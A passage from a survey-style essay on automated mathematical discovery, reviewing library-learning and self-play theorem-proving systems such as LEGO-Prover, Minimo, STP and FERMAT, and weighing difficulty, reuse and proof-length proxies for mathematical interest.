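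The network also proposed 1,923 valid theorems that were not in the library. Of these, 1,907 came from the expanded proofs and 16 from proofs as people had written them. Zhou and colleagues report that the 16 were used an average of 733.5 times each after they rewrote the library, but this average is misleading because one theorem accounted for 8,594 of the 11,736 uses and two were never used. Only 684 of the 1,923 theorems were used at all. The ten most used accounted for over 78% of the reduction in the library's size, though most of them had proofs of fewer than ten steps. Use counts here favor small, routine facts, as citation counts do in Mathlib.

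The new theorems helped an existing prover, Holophrasm, to prove more. When Zhou and colleagues trained it on the rewritten library, it proved 632 of 2,720 test theorems, compared with 557 when trained on the original. About 31% of the successful proofs used at least one new theorem.

REFACTOR learned from human choices, so its output is not an intrinsic proxy for interest. It does show that these choices follow patterns that a program can partly detect from the proofs. Zhou and colleagues were struck that the rewritten library was about 400,000 steps smaller, although they had not trained the network to compress anything. This suggests that the pieces people tend to pick out as lemmas often save space, but not that people pick them for that reason.

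### LEGO-Prover and its 22,532 lemmas

Large language models raised hopes that a program could write useful lemmas without a separate method for finding repeated patterns. *LEGO-Prover* (Wang, Xin and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with two parts, a prover that tries to solve problems and an evolver that tries to improve the library. The prover breaks an informal proof into steps, lists lemmas that might help, retrieves some from the library and writes a complete proof for the proof assistant Isabelle to check. The evolver proves lemmas that the prover has listed and rewrites existing ones to make them more general. Both parts used versions of GPT-3.5.

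Wang and colleagues tested LEGO-Prover on miniF2F, a collection of 488 problems at the level of school mathematics competitions, split evenly into validation and test sets. It solved 57.0% of the validation problems and 50.0% of the test problems, up from previous bests of 48.0% and 45.5%. It accumulated 22,532 lemmas. To check whether these lemmas were responsible for the gains, Wang and colleagues removed the library and the evolver. The success rate on the validation set after 50 attempts per problem fell from 50.4% to 47.1%, or about eight problems.

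Wang and colleagues also inspected 135 of the solved problems by hand. Retrieved lemmas had helped with 24% of them, or about 32 problems. In roughly half of these cases the prover had copied the lemma into its proof, and in the others it had written a new lemma modelled on the retrieved one. These figures do not show whether any lemma was used for more than one problem, as lemmas in a library are meant to be.

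### Used once or used again?

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked this in the logs that Wang and colleagues had released. They counted a lemma as reused if it appeared in at least two solutions. The logs covered the final, successful attempts at 495 problems, counting a problem twice if the system solved it from both a human-written and a machine-written informal proof. Only 1,233 lemmas, about 6% of the total, had appeared in the prover's instructions for these attempts. Exactly one occurred word for word in two solutions, and none in three. A looser search for lemma names alone found six cases of reuse.

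Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then removed all sharing between problems by giving each problem its own library. They ran both versions twice on 12 problems, with 50 attempts per problem, and the version without sharing solved only one problem fewer. The test is very small, and it puts library learning at a disadvantage because 12 problems offer few opportunities for reuse. Still, the result fits their suggestion that the system gains mostly from working on the same problem repeatedly and correcting its mistakes.

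Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found a similar pattern in TroVE, a system that builds a library of Python functions for solving mathematical word problems. On 3,201 test questions, TroVE learned 15 functions and reused two of them, in a total of three correct solutions. They then prevented TroVE from using its library but kept the number of attempts the same. Average accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, and the rise was statistically significant in two.

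LEGO-Prover's lemmas might still have been useful as models to imitate. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, looked for this with three newer language models. They scored how much of a lemma would have to change for it to appear inside a solution. Retrieved lemmas were closer to at least one solution than unretrieved ones were, so the prover was borrowing from them. But the difference disappeared when Berlot-Attwell and colleagues counted only lemmas that resembled two or more solutions. With GPT-4o-mini, which they ran on the whole test half three times, 13 of 189 solutions contained a retrieved lemma word for word, and no lemma appeared in more than one.

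They also compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that asks the language model to turn an informal proof directly into an Isabelle proof. One attempt by LEGO-Prover cost about six times as much as one by the simpler method, and about 14 times as much with o3-mini, largely because the evolver must also run. The table gives the average share of problems solved over three trials.

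| Model and share of test problems | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover appears to be better, but the advantage disappears after accounting for the computing it uses. These two models were tested on only about 49 and 24 problems, but the result for GPT-4o-mini is based on all 244. Together with the lack of reuse, this is strong evidence that LEGO-Prover's success did not come from its growing library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the gains of other systems of this kind also come from extra computing, since they knew of none whose evaluation had accounted for it. All the models they tested are now old, so the results do not show whether a current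 model would build a more useful library.

A reuse score could hardly rank the lemmas in LEGO-Prover's library, because almost all of them would score 0 or 1. This may be partly because competition problems tend to need different ideas, whereas the exercises for DreamCoder and Peano came in families that shared a lot of structure. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues similarly think that the word problems for TroVE may be too varied to reward new functions. They propose testing library learning on artificial problems generated from a known library, so that researchers could tell whether a system had missed reusable pieces or there were none to find.

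## Self-play that rewards hard but provable conjectures

A program can train by self-play, setting its own problems and trying to solve them, rather than taking problems from people. For a theorem prover, the problems are conjectures, and the system needs a rule for choosing which to pose. One simple rule is to prefer conjectures that the prover can only just prove. This differs from PowerPlay, which looks for the easiest task that its solver cannot yet do.

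### How Minimo sets its own problems

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that starts with the axioms of one area of mathematics and a small language model with random parameters. At the start, the model has not been trained on any mathematics or English. It writes conjectures, rates the possible next steps in a proof, and estimates whether an unfinished proof is likely to succeed.

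A random model would almost never write a well-formed statement, so Minimo restricts the model's choice at each step to symbols that could come next in one. In arithmetic, for example, a statement may begin with an equals sign, which Peano's notation puts first. Two numbers must follow, and each may be 0, the successor of a number, a sum or a product. This rules out gibberish but allows false statements such as 2 + 1 = 0. Minimo discards any statement that is unfinished after 150 symbols, which happens in fewer than 10% of cases.

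It then tries to prove each conjecture in Peano by building a tree of partial proofs. It concentrates on the branches that the model rates highly and gives up after extending the tree 1,000 times.

When Minimo finds a proof, it measures the statement's difficulty by how low a probability the model gave the proof's steps. If the model gave each step of a five-step proof a probability of 1/4, the whole proof has a probability of 1/1,024, or 10 bits. If the model later gives each step 0.9, the same proof counts as less than 1 bit. Poesia and colleagues checked that proofs with more bits tend to take longer to find.

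After each round, Minimo labels the hardest 10% of the statements as hard, the easiest 50% as trivial and the rest as easy. It trains the model to write statements that match a given label, then prompts the model with the "hard" label in the next round.

In each of the first batches, Minimo proves only about 10–20% of its conjectures. A failed search would normally teach it very little, but most searches derive some true facts along the way. For instance, a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 may come across a proof of 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo then treats 2 + 1 = 3 as if it had been the goal, removes the unnecessary steps, and trains on the result. This technique, called hindsight relabelling, can extract hundreds of new true statements from a single search, and the model learns from them how to prove things and what true statements look like. Minimo only keeps statements it has not seen before, because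 otherwise facts such as 0 = 0 would swamp the rest.

### Harder conjectures and a better prover

Poesia and colleagues ran Minimo for five rounds of 200 conjectures in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. A group is a set with an operation that resembles multiplication, an identity element e that changes nothing, and an inverse g⁻¹ for every element g. The experiment's axioms also made the order of multiplication irrelevant, which is not true of all groups.

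The table shows how the proofs of Minimo's own conjectures grew, leaving out statements that it found by relabelling.

| Area | Average steps, start to end | Longest proof, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 to 5 | 4 to 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 to 4.21 | 5 to 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 to 3.35 | 4 to 7 |

Longer proofs do not necessarily mean harder conjectures, because the prover was changing too. Poesia and colleagues saved the model after each round and measured the probability that every saved version gave to the proofs from all the rounds. Each version generally gave lower probabilities to proofs from later rounds, so the conjectures were getting harder. Later versions generally gave the same proofs higher probabilities than earlier versions did, even when they had not trained on those conjectures, so the prover was improving. The gains became smaller towards the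 end.

They also tested Minimo on basic laws of logic from Stephen Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics* and on ten levels from the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to use Lean by having them prove facts about arithmetic. (The paper gives the number of laws as 35, but its appendix lists 30.) Minimo had not trained on either set, but it solved more of both as training went on. It proved four of the logic theorems only after the last round, including the law that if A ↔ B and B ↔ C, then A ↔ C. The final version was also the only one to prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on m and a series of substitutions. Its proof of the induction step took 12 steps, compared with 7 in a human proof.

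This is good evidence that a program can get better at proving human theorems by practising on problems it invents, though the theorems were very simple. Kleene's list begins with A → A, and one of the ten levels is only to prove that xy + z = xy + z. The test is less informative about taste, because Minimo received these theorems as goals and didn't have to think of them or pick them out as worth stating.

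### Needless assumptions and 0 = 0

Minimo worked much less well without relabelling. In all three areas, its provable conjectures became easy and stayed easy. In arithmetic, the share of conjectures that it proved rose sharply because it was mostly writing trivial statements. These had new combinations of assumptions that the proofs did not need, and the conclusion was often 0 = 0. An example would be "If 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 × 0 = 1, then 0 = 0".

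Minimo's way of measuring difficulty may have contributed. The labels are relative, so the hardest tenth of a batch counts as hard even when all the proofs are easy. Peano also requires a proof step to introduce each assumption, so adding assumptions to 0 = 0 makes its proof longer and less probable, although the extra steps involve no mathematics.

Relabelling prevented this collapse but did not make the conjectures interesting. In group theory, the early ones included e = e. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof, at nine steps, was that for every g,

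if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

Multiplying by e changes nothing, so the left side of the conclusion is e and the right side is (g⁻¹)². The conjecture therefore amounts to "if e = (g⁻¹)², then e = (g⁻¹)²", which has the form A → A. A mathematician would be very unlikely to find it interesting.

Poesia and colleagues say that Minimo usually made its conjectures harder by making them longer and more complicated. They attribute this to its fixed library. Minimo cannot store a theorem for later use or define anything new, so it has to prove every statement directly from the axioms. A mathematician can pose a harder problem by asking a short question about a concept that took years to develop, but Minimo can only add symbols. Poesia and colleagues suggest using measures of usefulness or interest to decide what a growing library should keep.

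### STP and its filters

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, apply the same idea to a model already trained on a good deal of mathematics. Their Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) works in Lean and Isabelle, where the number of possible next steps is infinite, unlike in Peano. In the main experiment, Dong and Ma started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, and trained it further on Mathlib and other proofs.

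The model acts as both conjecturer and prover. As conjecturer, it receives a theorem with its proof and usually a lemma from that proof, and it writes a related statement. As prover, it makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each unproved statement in LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 problems translated from ordinary mathematical language. Dong and Ma then select the conjectures that will train the conjecturer:

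1. The prover must succeed in at least one attempt but in no more than a quarter of them, so between 1 and 8 times out of 32.
2. The proof must use the lemma that the conjecturer received.
3. The length of the shortest proof found, divided by the length of the conjecture, must not be in the lowest 20% of the conjectures that remain.
4. The conjectures that are left get weights that make them resemble the unproved LeanWorkbook statements as closely as possible.

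The third condition, which Dong and Ma call an elegancy filter, is a version of the proof-to-statement ratio. They added it to discourage conjectures that are artificially hard because their goals are complicated. It should catch conjectures like Minimo's nine-step one about e. The filter removes only the lowest-scoring conjectures and gives no extra credit for very high scores, so it is less vulnerable to statements like Con(n) than a program built to maximise the ratio.

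Without the weights, the conjecturer could earn its reward by producing one kind of statement over and over. LeanWorkbook covers algebra, number theory, calculus and other topics, and the weights keep the conjectures spread across them. Dong and Ma also limit how often any one lemma appears in the conjecturer's instructions, because facts such as "squares are never negative" came up far too often. Rewarding difficulty alone evidently did not produce enough variety, so they used problems written by people to restore it.

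STP proved far more than earlier systems that trained only on existing problems. Over 48 rounds, it generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with a previous best of 13.2%. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found 13 unprovable, so the highest possible score is well below 100%. With 3,200 attempts per problem, STP solved 65.0% of the miniF2F test problems and 8 of the 644 university competition problems in PutnamBench. These were the best results at the time for systems that write whole proofs in one go, but provers have since improved a great deal. AlphaNeural lists a score of 93.3% on miniF2F for a later model, OProver-32B, with only 32 attempts per problem.

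The benefit of having the model pose its own problems is clearest in the Isabelle experiment. At one stage, the prover made 2.5 million attempts at the unproved LeanWorkbook statements and only 131 were correct, so it had almost nothing to learn from them. But it proved at least 47% of its own conjectures. Including the conjectures in the final training also raised scores on two other benchmarks by about 2–3%.

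Dong and Ma print three conjectures from the last round of the Lean experiment, which they selected by hand to show the quality of STP's output:

- If 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and n ≥ 1, then (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ. The starting theorem was (1 + x)² ≥ 1 + x².
- The remainder when xⁿ − 1 is divided by x − 1 is at most 1. The starting theorem was that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1.
- If 0 < a ≤ 1, then a + a/4 + a/16 + … = a/(1 − 1/4). The starting theorem was the same sum for one particular value of a.

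These conjectures are recognisable mathematics and much better than Minimo's, but none is quite what a mathematician would have written. The inequality in the first is weaker than it needs to be, since (1 + x)ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ is also true and, unlike STP's version, includes the starting theorem as the case n = 2. The remainder in the second is always 0, and Dong and Ma call this conjecture unusual. The third is a sensible generalisation, but it has an unnecessary assumption, since the formula holds for every real number a.

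STP's better conjectures are weak evidence that difficulty is a good proxy for interest, because the model had learned from human proofs, the starting theorems came from human problems, and the weights pulled its output towards similar problems. A later system has a similar limitation. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) reports that a loop of conjecturing and proving rediscovered a research-level theorem, but leaves "deeper and more insightful mathematical statements" to future work.

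### When self-play can keep growing

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, ask when a system of this kind can keep proving more theorems. They treat all theorems as points in a graph, where linked theorems are about equally hard for every prover of a given type, though one need not follow from the other. The conjecturer picks a random neighbour of a theorem with a known proof, and the system keeps this new theorem if the prover succeeds on it often enough.

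The framework assumes that the system starts with some theorems and their proofs, that it can list the neighbours of any theorem, and that training on theorems with known proofs makes the prover reliable on all but a small share ε of similar ones. The graph must also be infinite and well connected. In the simplest case, this means that for some constant κ, at least 1/κ of the links from every finite set of theorems lead outside the set, counting each link between two members twice.

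An infinite tree in which every theorem has four neighbours meets this condition with κ = 2. An infinite line of theorems fails it because a block of a thousand consecutive theorems has only two links to the outside. One of Chen and Li's examples, a family of problems about finding an unknown exponent, forms a closed loop and also fails.

Under these assumptions, Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the prover can reliably prove after t rounds is at least a constant times

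((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

provided that ε is less than 1/(2κ²). With κ = 2 and ε = 0.05, the expression in the outer brackets is 0.95/0.875, or about 1.086. The guaranteed number then grows by about 18% a round, which multiplies it by about 5 in ten rounds and by about 14 million in a hundred.

So a conjecturer that wanders at random, with no measure of what is interesting, is enough for exponential growth. But the theorem is only about the number of results. Suppose we start with one true statement and make three new ones by joining it to each of three axioms with AND, then do the same to every new statement. The results form a tree in which every statement except the first has four neighbours. If the provers handle AND reliably, neighbouring statements are about equally hard to prove. The system could therefore grow exponentially, as the theorem describes, without ever proving anything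 worth knowing.

Chen and Li note that a prover can know many very similar theorems, and they connect this with the artificial conjectures of Minimo and STP. To reward diversity, they count the theorems within a few links of what the prover already knows, so a system gains more by moving into a new region than by adding to a familiar one.

For example, suppose that theorems come in clusters of 100, and that each theorem's neighbours are all the others in its cluster plus four in other clusters. A random move leaves the cluster with probability 4/103, or about 4%. Chen and Li's improved conjecturer compares where short random walks from each neighbour lead, and favours neighbours whose walks overlap little. In a symmetrical family of such graphs, it leaves the cluster with probability roughly 4/5.

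This would probably reduce repetition, but a program can also be diverse by producing many kinds of trivia. The work is theoretical, so we don't know how well the method would do with a real prover. Chen and Li also point out that their conjecturer cannot combine two theorems to suggest a third, and that it does not adapt to what is hard for the current prover. Such adaptation is the central feature of Minimo and STP.

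### What difficulty measures

Difficulty depends on both the statement and the prover. The five-step proof fell from 10 bits to less than 1 bit only because the prover improved. A prover with different training might have found the same theorem easy from the start.

Under STP's rule, the conjecturer earns a reward for a theorem only when the prover succeeds in some of its attempts, but no more than a quarter. Most theorems that the prover eventually masters will pass through this range at some point, and would earn a reward if the conjecturer proposed them then. The reward therefore depends largely on how capable the prover is at the time, and hardly at all on whether the theorem matters. Euclid's theorem about primes and the feeble statement about remainders could earn the same reward in the same round.

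STP's rule suits a curriculum, because a student should stop doing exercises that have become easy, but it doesn't suit a ranking of lasting value. With mathematicians as the provers, it would give Euclid's theorem a score of zero for being too easy, and it would have given Fermat's Last Theorem zero for centuries because no one could prove it. Compression progress also fades as the learner improves, but it requires the learner to have discovered some pattern, whereas a statement can be difficult just because it is cluttered.

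Recording how hard each theorem was when the prover first proved it could make the score permanent, but the score would then depend on the order in which the prover learned things. Keeping one prover fixed would avoid this, though the ranking would reflect that prover's quirks. The length of the shortest possible proof does not depend on any prover, but using it would again give high scores to Con(n) and other dull statements with enormous proofs.

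There is still a good case for rewarding difficulty. It takes little extra computation to measure, since the system has to attempt the proofs anyway, and it can be used in any formal system without human labels. It excludes statements that the prover can prove easily or cannot prove at all, which together make up most of what a program could write. Minimo and STP both became better provers by using it. People do something similar. Dong and Ma point out that mathematicians learn by working on variations of known results, and a good supervisor gives a student a problem that is hard but not hopeless.

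Difficulty might also become a better guide to interest as provers improve. Minimo's conjecture about e was hard only for a prover that had not learned to cancel e. A prover that simplified such expressions automatically would prove it easily, so the conjecturer would have to find another source of difficulty. If provers kept improving in this way, each kind of padding would eventually stop making statements hard, and the statements that remained hard might be the ones that need a new idea. On this view, Minimo's conjectures were dull because its prover was weak and trained for only five rounds.

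I think this is the best argument for the proxy, but it assumes that padding will run out. Some kinds never will if the standard conjectures of complexity theory are right, because infinitely many always-false formulas have no short proof that they are always false. A conjecturer could keep producing slightly larger ones as long as the prover kept improving, and each would be hard but provable when it appeared.

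## Self-play that rewards reusable or compact theorems

Poesia and colleagues blamed Minimo's cluttered conjectures on its fixed library. Several later systems keep some of what they prove or define and build on it, so they need a rule for what to keep. A stored theorem is most valuable when later proofs use it, and most of these rules try to reward usefulness more than difficulty.

### Proofs as moves on a stack

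Ota and colleagues give their program only the four moves of their proof game. Three moves each put a different axiom on a stack, and the fourth applies modus ponens to the top two formulas. The program doesn't choose what to substitute for the letters in an axiom, because an algorithm finds the most general substitution that lets modus ponens apply.

For example, the program proves A → A in five moves. It puts Ax1 on the stack twice, then Ax2, and then applies modus ponens twice. The first modus ponens matches the front part of Ax2, A → (B → C), with the copy of Ax1 just below it, A → (B → A). This makes C the same as A and leaves (A → B) → (A → A). The second matches A → B with the remaining copy of Ax1 and leaves A → A.

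In each attempt, the program draws a goal at random from the theorems it has already reached and makes at most seven moves. Random play supplies the first goals. Whenever the stack holds a single formula, that formula is a theorem and joins the pool of goals, even if it wasn't the goal of that attempt. An attempt might pass through theorems after one, three and seven moves and still miss its goal. A small neural network then trains on the moves that led to each of these theorems as if that theorem had been the goal, much like the hindsight relabelling in Minimo.

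A generation consists of 25 rounds of 8,192 attempts, or 204,800 in all. At the end, the program stores some of the theorems, and each becomes a new move that puts the theorem on the stack just like an axiom. A fresh network then starts learning with the larger set of moves. Ota and colleagues ran six generations and stored 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 theorems, for a library of 38.

Because of the seven-move limit, the program depends heavily on this library. A seven-move proof puts four formulas on the stack and uses modus ponens three times. In the first generation, the four formulas are axioms. In the second, each can be a theorem that took seven moves to prove, so the proof can be equivalent to 4 × 7 + 3 = 31 moves of the original game. By the sixth generation, the maximum is 8,191 moves.

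### Which theorems to store

Two rules decide what enters the library. One removes every theorem that is a special case of another candidate. For instance, (A → B) → (A → B) goes if A → A is available. The other rule ranks the remaining theorems by how reliably the current network can prove them again, and stores the least reliable ones. If a theorem has been the goal n times and the network has proved it m times, the estimated success rate is

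(m + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose the network has failed both times theorem P was the goal, and has succeeded four of the 48 times theorem Q was the goal. The estimate is 1/4 for P and 5/50, or 1/10, for Q, so the program stores Q first. The raw success rates, 0 for P and 1/12 for Q, would have put P first after only two failures. The formula treats every theorem as if it already had one success and one failure, which keeps the estimate near 1/2 until there is some evidence. This makes a difference once the pool is large. If 204,800 attempts are spread evenly over 20,000 theorems, each theorem is the goal only about ten times.

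Minimo and STP use difficulty to choose exercises, while Ota and colleagues use it to choose which theorems to store. Neither rule measures reuse. Ota and colleagues expect a stored theorem to replace a difficult part of some later proof, but their program never checks whether later proofs use it.

The rule against special cases also lets through a good deal of clutter. One stored theorem is

(A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

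which is Ax2 with an idle assumption D. Another is (¬A → ¬(B → (C → B))) → A, which means that A holds if its denial would contradict Ax1. A logician would normally write ¬¬A → A for this kind of argument. Neither theorem is a substitution instance of a simpler one, so the rule has no reason to remove it.

### How many known laws turned up?

The program found tens of thousands of theorems, which cover 9 of the 30 laws from Kleene's textbook that Poesia and colleagues used to test Minimo. Minimo was given the laws as goals, whereas this program had to find them on its own, so the result is a closer test of discovery. GPT-5 at its highest effort setting proved seven of the 30 in the same formal system, with one attempt at each. Ota and colleagues offer this comparison as a sign that the proofs are hard to find and do not claim that their program is the better prover.

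They say the nine laws suggest that the discoveries include theorems meaningful to people. That is true, but the nine make up less than one in a thousand of the tens of thousands of discoveries. An unselective search might also have found some of them. A stack can end with a single formula only after an odd number of moves, and with three axioms there are 3 + 9 + 54 + 405 = 471 ways to do this within seven moves. A computer could try all of them almost instantly, while the program made 204,800 attempts in its first generation.

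With 20 stored theorems there are about 1.4 million ways, and with all 38 there are about 14 million. The choice of which theorems to store therefore limits what the program can find from the second generation on. A run that stored theorems at random would show how much the two rules contribute, but Ota and colleagues do not report one.

### Do the stored theorems help another prover?

Ota and colleagues tested the much smaller selection of 38 stored theorems by giving the list to language models as extra moves. GPT-4o and the versions of GPT-5 solved more of Kleene's laws with the list than without it. The paper gives three examples of laws that GPT-5 solved only with the list.

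One of them is A → (¬A → B), which means that anything follows from a contradiction. The successful proof used two stored theorems, the padded version of Ax2 and the law ¬A → (A → B). The two can be combined as follows:

1. Put Ax1, ¬A → (A → B) and the padded axiom on the stack.
2. Modus ponens gives D → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B)).
3. Put Ax2 on the stack. Modus ponens gives (D → (¬A → A)) → (D → (¬A → B)).
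4. Modus ponens with Ax1 makes D the same as A and gives A → (¬A → B).

This takes seven moves, whereas replacing the padded axiom with Ax2 and another copy of Ax1 takes nine. So the idle assumption, which looks just like the padding in Minimo's conjectures, saves two moves by holding a place for A. Ota and colleagues remark that this theorem's usefulness is not obvious at first glance, and a person tidying the library would probably have deleted it.

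The theorem is only needed because the proofs are written in a Hilbert system, though. In natural deduction, one can assume A at any point and discharge the assumption later, without using a theorem to keep track of it. The program has found a useful theorem for writing Hilbert proofs, but that doesn't quite make it a good theorem of logic.

The experiment's only control is the empty list. Any 38 true formulas that save a few moves might have helped, including ones picked at random from the program's discoveries. A comparison with 38 textbook laws would also have shown whether the program's choices are as good as human ones. The models had only one attempt at each of 30 problems, so a single lucky proof changes the success rate by more than three percentage points. The results are reasonable evidence that the library is useful, but weak evidence that the two rules made it useful.

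### Rewarding theorems for being used

*Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics*, by Kasriel, Lu and colleagues (2025), rewards use more directly by adding a test of usefulness to Minimo's cycle of conjecturing and proving. Its framework, UseFor, measures a theorem's usefulness by whether later proofs reuse it and by how much it raises the likelihood of finding proofs.

The two criteria can favour different lemmas. Suppose a prover gives a proof a probability of 1/1,024, and this rises to 1/32 when a certain lemma is available. The lemma makes the proof 32 times as likely, a gain of 5 bits. A lemma like x + 0 = x might appear in hundreds of proofs but yield a much smaller gain in each, because the prover could easily have managed without it. Counting bits as well as uses should therefore reduce a plain reuse count's bias towards routine facts. Unlike the saving in steps, the gain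 also depends on how hard the prover found the missing steps, so it will change as the prover learns.

Kasriel and colleagues trained a model from scratch in arithmetic, propositional logic and group theory, the same three areas as Minimo. They measured how often proofs used the model's lemmas and asked a language model to evaluate how useful the lemmas were. They report that the model generated many useful theorems by both measures.

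The number of uses is close to what the training rewards, so a good result on that measure mainly shows that the training worked. The language model's rating is more independent, but it reintroduces human taste, because the model learned what useful mathematics looks like from human writing. It also measures how useful a theorem looks, and a theorem that looks useful may not help anyone prove anything. Ota and colleagues make this point about the study and present their own experiment as the missing step. The padded axiom suggests that a theorem can also be useful without looking useful, since a judge who went by appearance would probably have marked it down.

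### Rewarding long proofs of short statements

The proof-to-statement ratio can be computed without any record of later use, so it is a convenient reward. According to Gangloff, *Learning to discover interesting mathematics* (Patel, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio as its only criterion. Unlike STP's filter, such a reward encourages a program to seek out statements like Con(n) and to write needlessly long proofs.

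A growing library creates a further difficulty, because the program must either count a proof's moves as written or expand its lemmas first. The seven-move proof of A → (¬A → B) has a ratio of moves to symbols of 1, since the statement has seven symbols when ¬A is written out as A → ⊥. If moves were counted as written, every lemma that shortened the proof would lower this ratio, so the program would be penalised for building a useful library.

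Expanding the lemmas removes the penalty but lets the program raise its score by using a lemma it does not need. Both lemmas have seven-move proofs from the axioms, so the proof of A → (¬A → B) grows to 7 + 6 + 6 = 19 moves, and the ratio rises to 19/7, about 2.7. The nine-move proof, which does not use the padded axiom, expands to only 15 moves, for a ratio of about 2.1. The unneeded lemma therefore raises the score by more than a quarter. Using the shortest known expanded proof would help, but only if the program were rewarded for looking for shorter ones.

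### Definitions as moves

The programs discussed so far produce only theorems, but a large part of mathematical taste lies in choosing definitions. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes FERMAT, an environment where a program builds a theory out of definitions, conjectures and theorems. The theory is a graph that links each item to the items it came from. At each step, the program applies one of nine rules for making definitions or four rules for making conjectures, or uses a theorem prover to try to prove or refute a conjecture. The rules extend those of HR.

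A short chain of definitions leads from counting to the primes:

1. Repeating "add one" gives addition.
2. Repeating addition, starting from zero, gives multiplication.
3. Asking whether some z satisfies y = x × z gives "x divides y".
4. Counting the numbers that divide y gives the number of divisors.
5. Asking whether this number is 2 gives the primes.

At each of these steps many other moves are possible, and most are unproductive. FERMAT stores examples and counterexamples for each definition, so for "divides" it might store the pair 2 and 4 as an example and the pair 2 and 3 as a counterexample. The prover for number theory, an existing program called Z3, gets two seconds per conjecture. Tsoukalas and colleagues also follow HR in forbidding a few moves, including any that would produce "P implies P". The theorem A → A therefore never appears, because people judged it uninteresting in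 advance.

### Evolving a measure of interest

The program chooses its moves using a measure of interest, a short piece of Python code that takes an item and the current graph and returns a number. The program samples definitions, favouring those with high scores, and tries out several moves that use them. It scores what each move would produce and then plays one, again favouring high scores.

Tsoukalas and colleagues generate the measure automatically, using FunSearch, an earlier method in which a language model reads successful programs and writes new ones, and their own variant, EvoAbstract. In both, GPT-4o-mini proposes new measures over 64 rounds, and each measure guides 16 trial runs. Every eighth round, EvoAbstract also asks the model to pick out reusable pieces of the best measures and store them as named functions. This resembles how DreamCoder builds its library, except that a language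 model chooses the pieces without calculating description length.

One measure counts the known items that a run produces. For number theory, Tsoukalas and colleagues listed 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures from an introductory textbook and a few famous open problems. The list ranges from the fact that every number divides itself to Goldbach's conjecture. They made a similar list of 67 items for the field with 27 elements, a finite number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

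Their hand-written baselines come from HR. One of them, comprehensibility, is 1 divided by the number of steps needed to construct an item. The table gives the average number of known items per one-minute run. The "successor" runs start from zero, "add one" and equality, while the "arithmetic" runs start from the numbers zero, one and two, along with addition, multiplication, divisibility, equality and the relation ≤.

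| Measure of interest | Successor | Arithmetic | 27-element field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Equal mix of HR measures | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| Best of 64 measures by GPT-4o | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The evolved measures are clearly better than the others on arithmetic and the finite field. The best of 64 measures that GPT-4o wrote without feedback did much worse, so picking the best of many attempts does not explain the advantage. EvoAbstract's extra step does not seem to help much. EvoAbstract was ahead of FunSearch only on arithmetic, where its four runs varied so widely that the difference means little. Tsoukalas and colleagues observe that EvoAbstract tends to improve quickly and then get stuck on the pieces it has stored.

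Some baselines may be weaker than they should be. The paper's novelty formula gives an item a higher score when more of the other items have the same examples, which is the opposite of what the name suggests. If the program used the formula as printed, that could explain why novelty did about as well as random moves.

### What the best measure rewards

The best EvoAbstract measure for the successor runs is a weighted sum of ten features. Influence has the largest weight, 0.2, and depends on how many items an item descends from and how many descend from it. An item's depth in the graph and its direct connections have weights of 0.15 each. Five features have a weight of 0.1 each: age, number of inputs, complexity, whether the item has a proof, and how distinctive its examples are. The balance of examples and counterexamples and the variety of rules used have weights of 0.05 each. The measure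 then multiplies the scores of definitions by 1.3 and those of conjectures by 1.2.

Almost half of the total weight thus goes to an item's place in the graph. This makes the measure closest to the reuse family of proxies, and to the suggestion by Barkeshli and colleagues that important statements are hubs. The measure does not include proof length. But connections alone are not enough. The measures GPT-4o wrote without feedback also tended to reward depth and connectedness, and Tsoukalas and colleagues found that this gave high scores to irrelevant early items, on which the program then built increasingly convoluted ones. Even the best evolved measures overrate equality, which leads to many redundant or empty statements.

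The evolved measure needs no human judgment when it runs, so it has the form of an intrinsic proxy, but the search selected it for producing items on a human list. Every point in the training came from something people had selected, so Gangloff's description of this kind of measure as learned from the program's own exploration, independently of what people select, seems wrong here. The evolved measures are better seen as a summary of where textbook concepts tend to lie in FERMAT's graph. Tsoukalas and colleagues evolved a separate measure for each starting point and did not report trying a measure outside the setting that produced it, so it is unclear how much of this summary would apply to other mathematics.

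Counting known items also gives a run no credit for inventing a valuable new concept and no penalty, beyond lost time, for producing a thousand worthless definitions. The list deliberately includes different versions of the same idea, such as two ways of defining even numbers, to reward the program for whichever version it finds. Twenty-four items may therefore represent fewer than twenty-four ideas.

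### Small domains and early results

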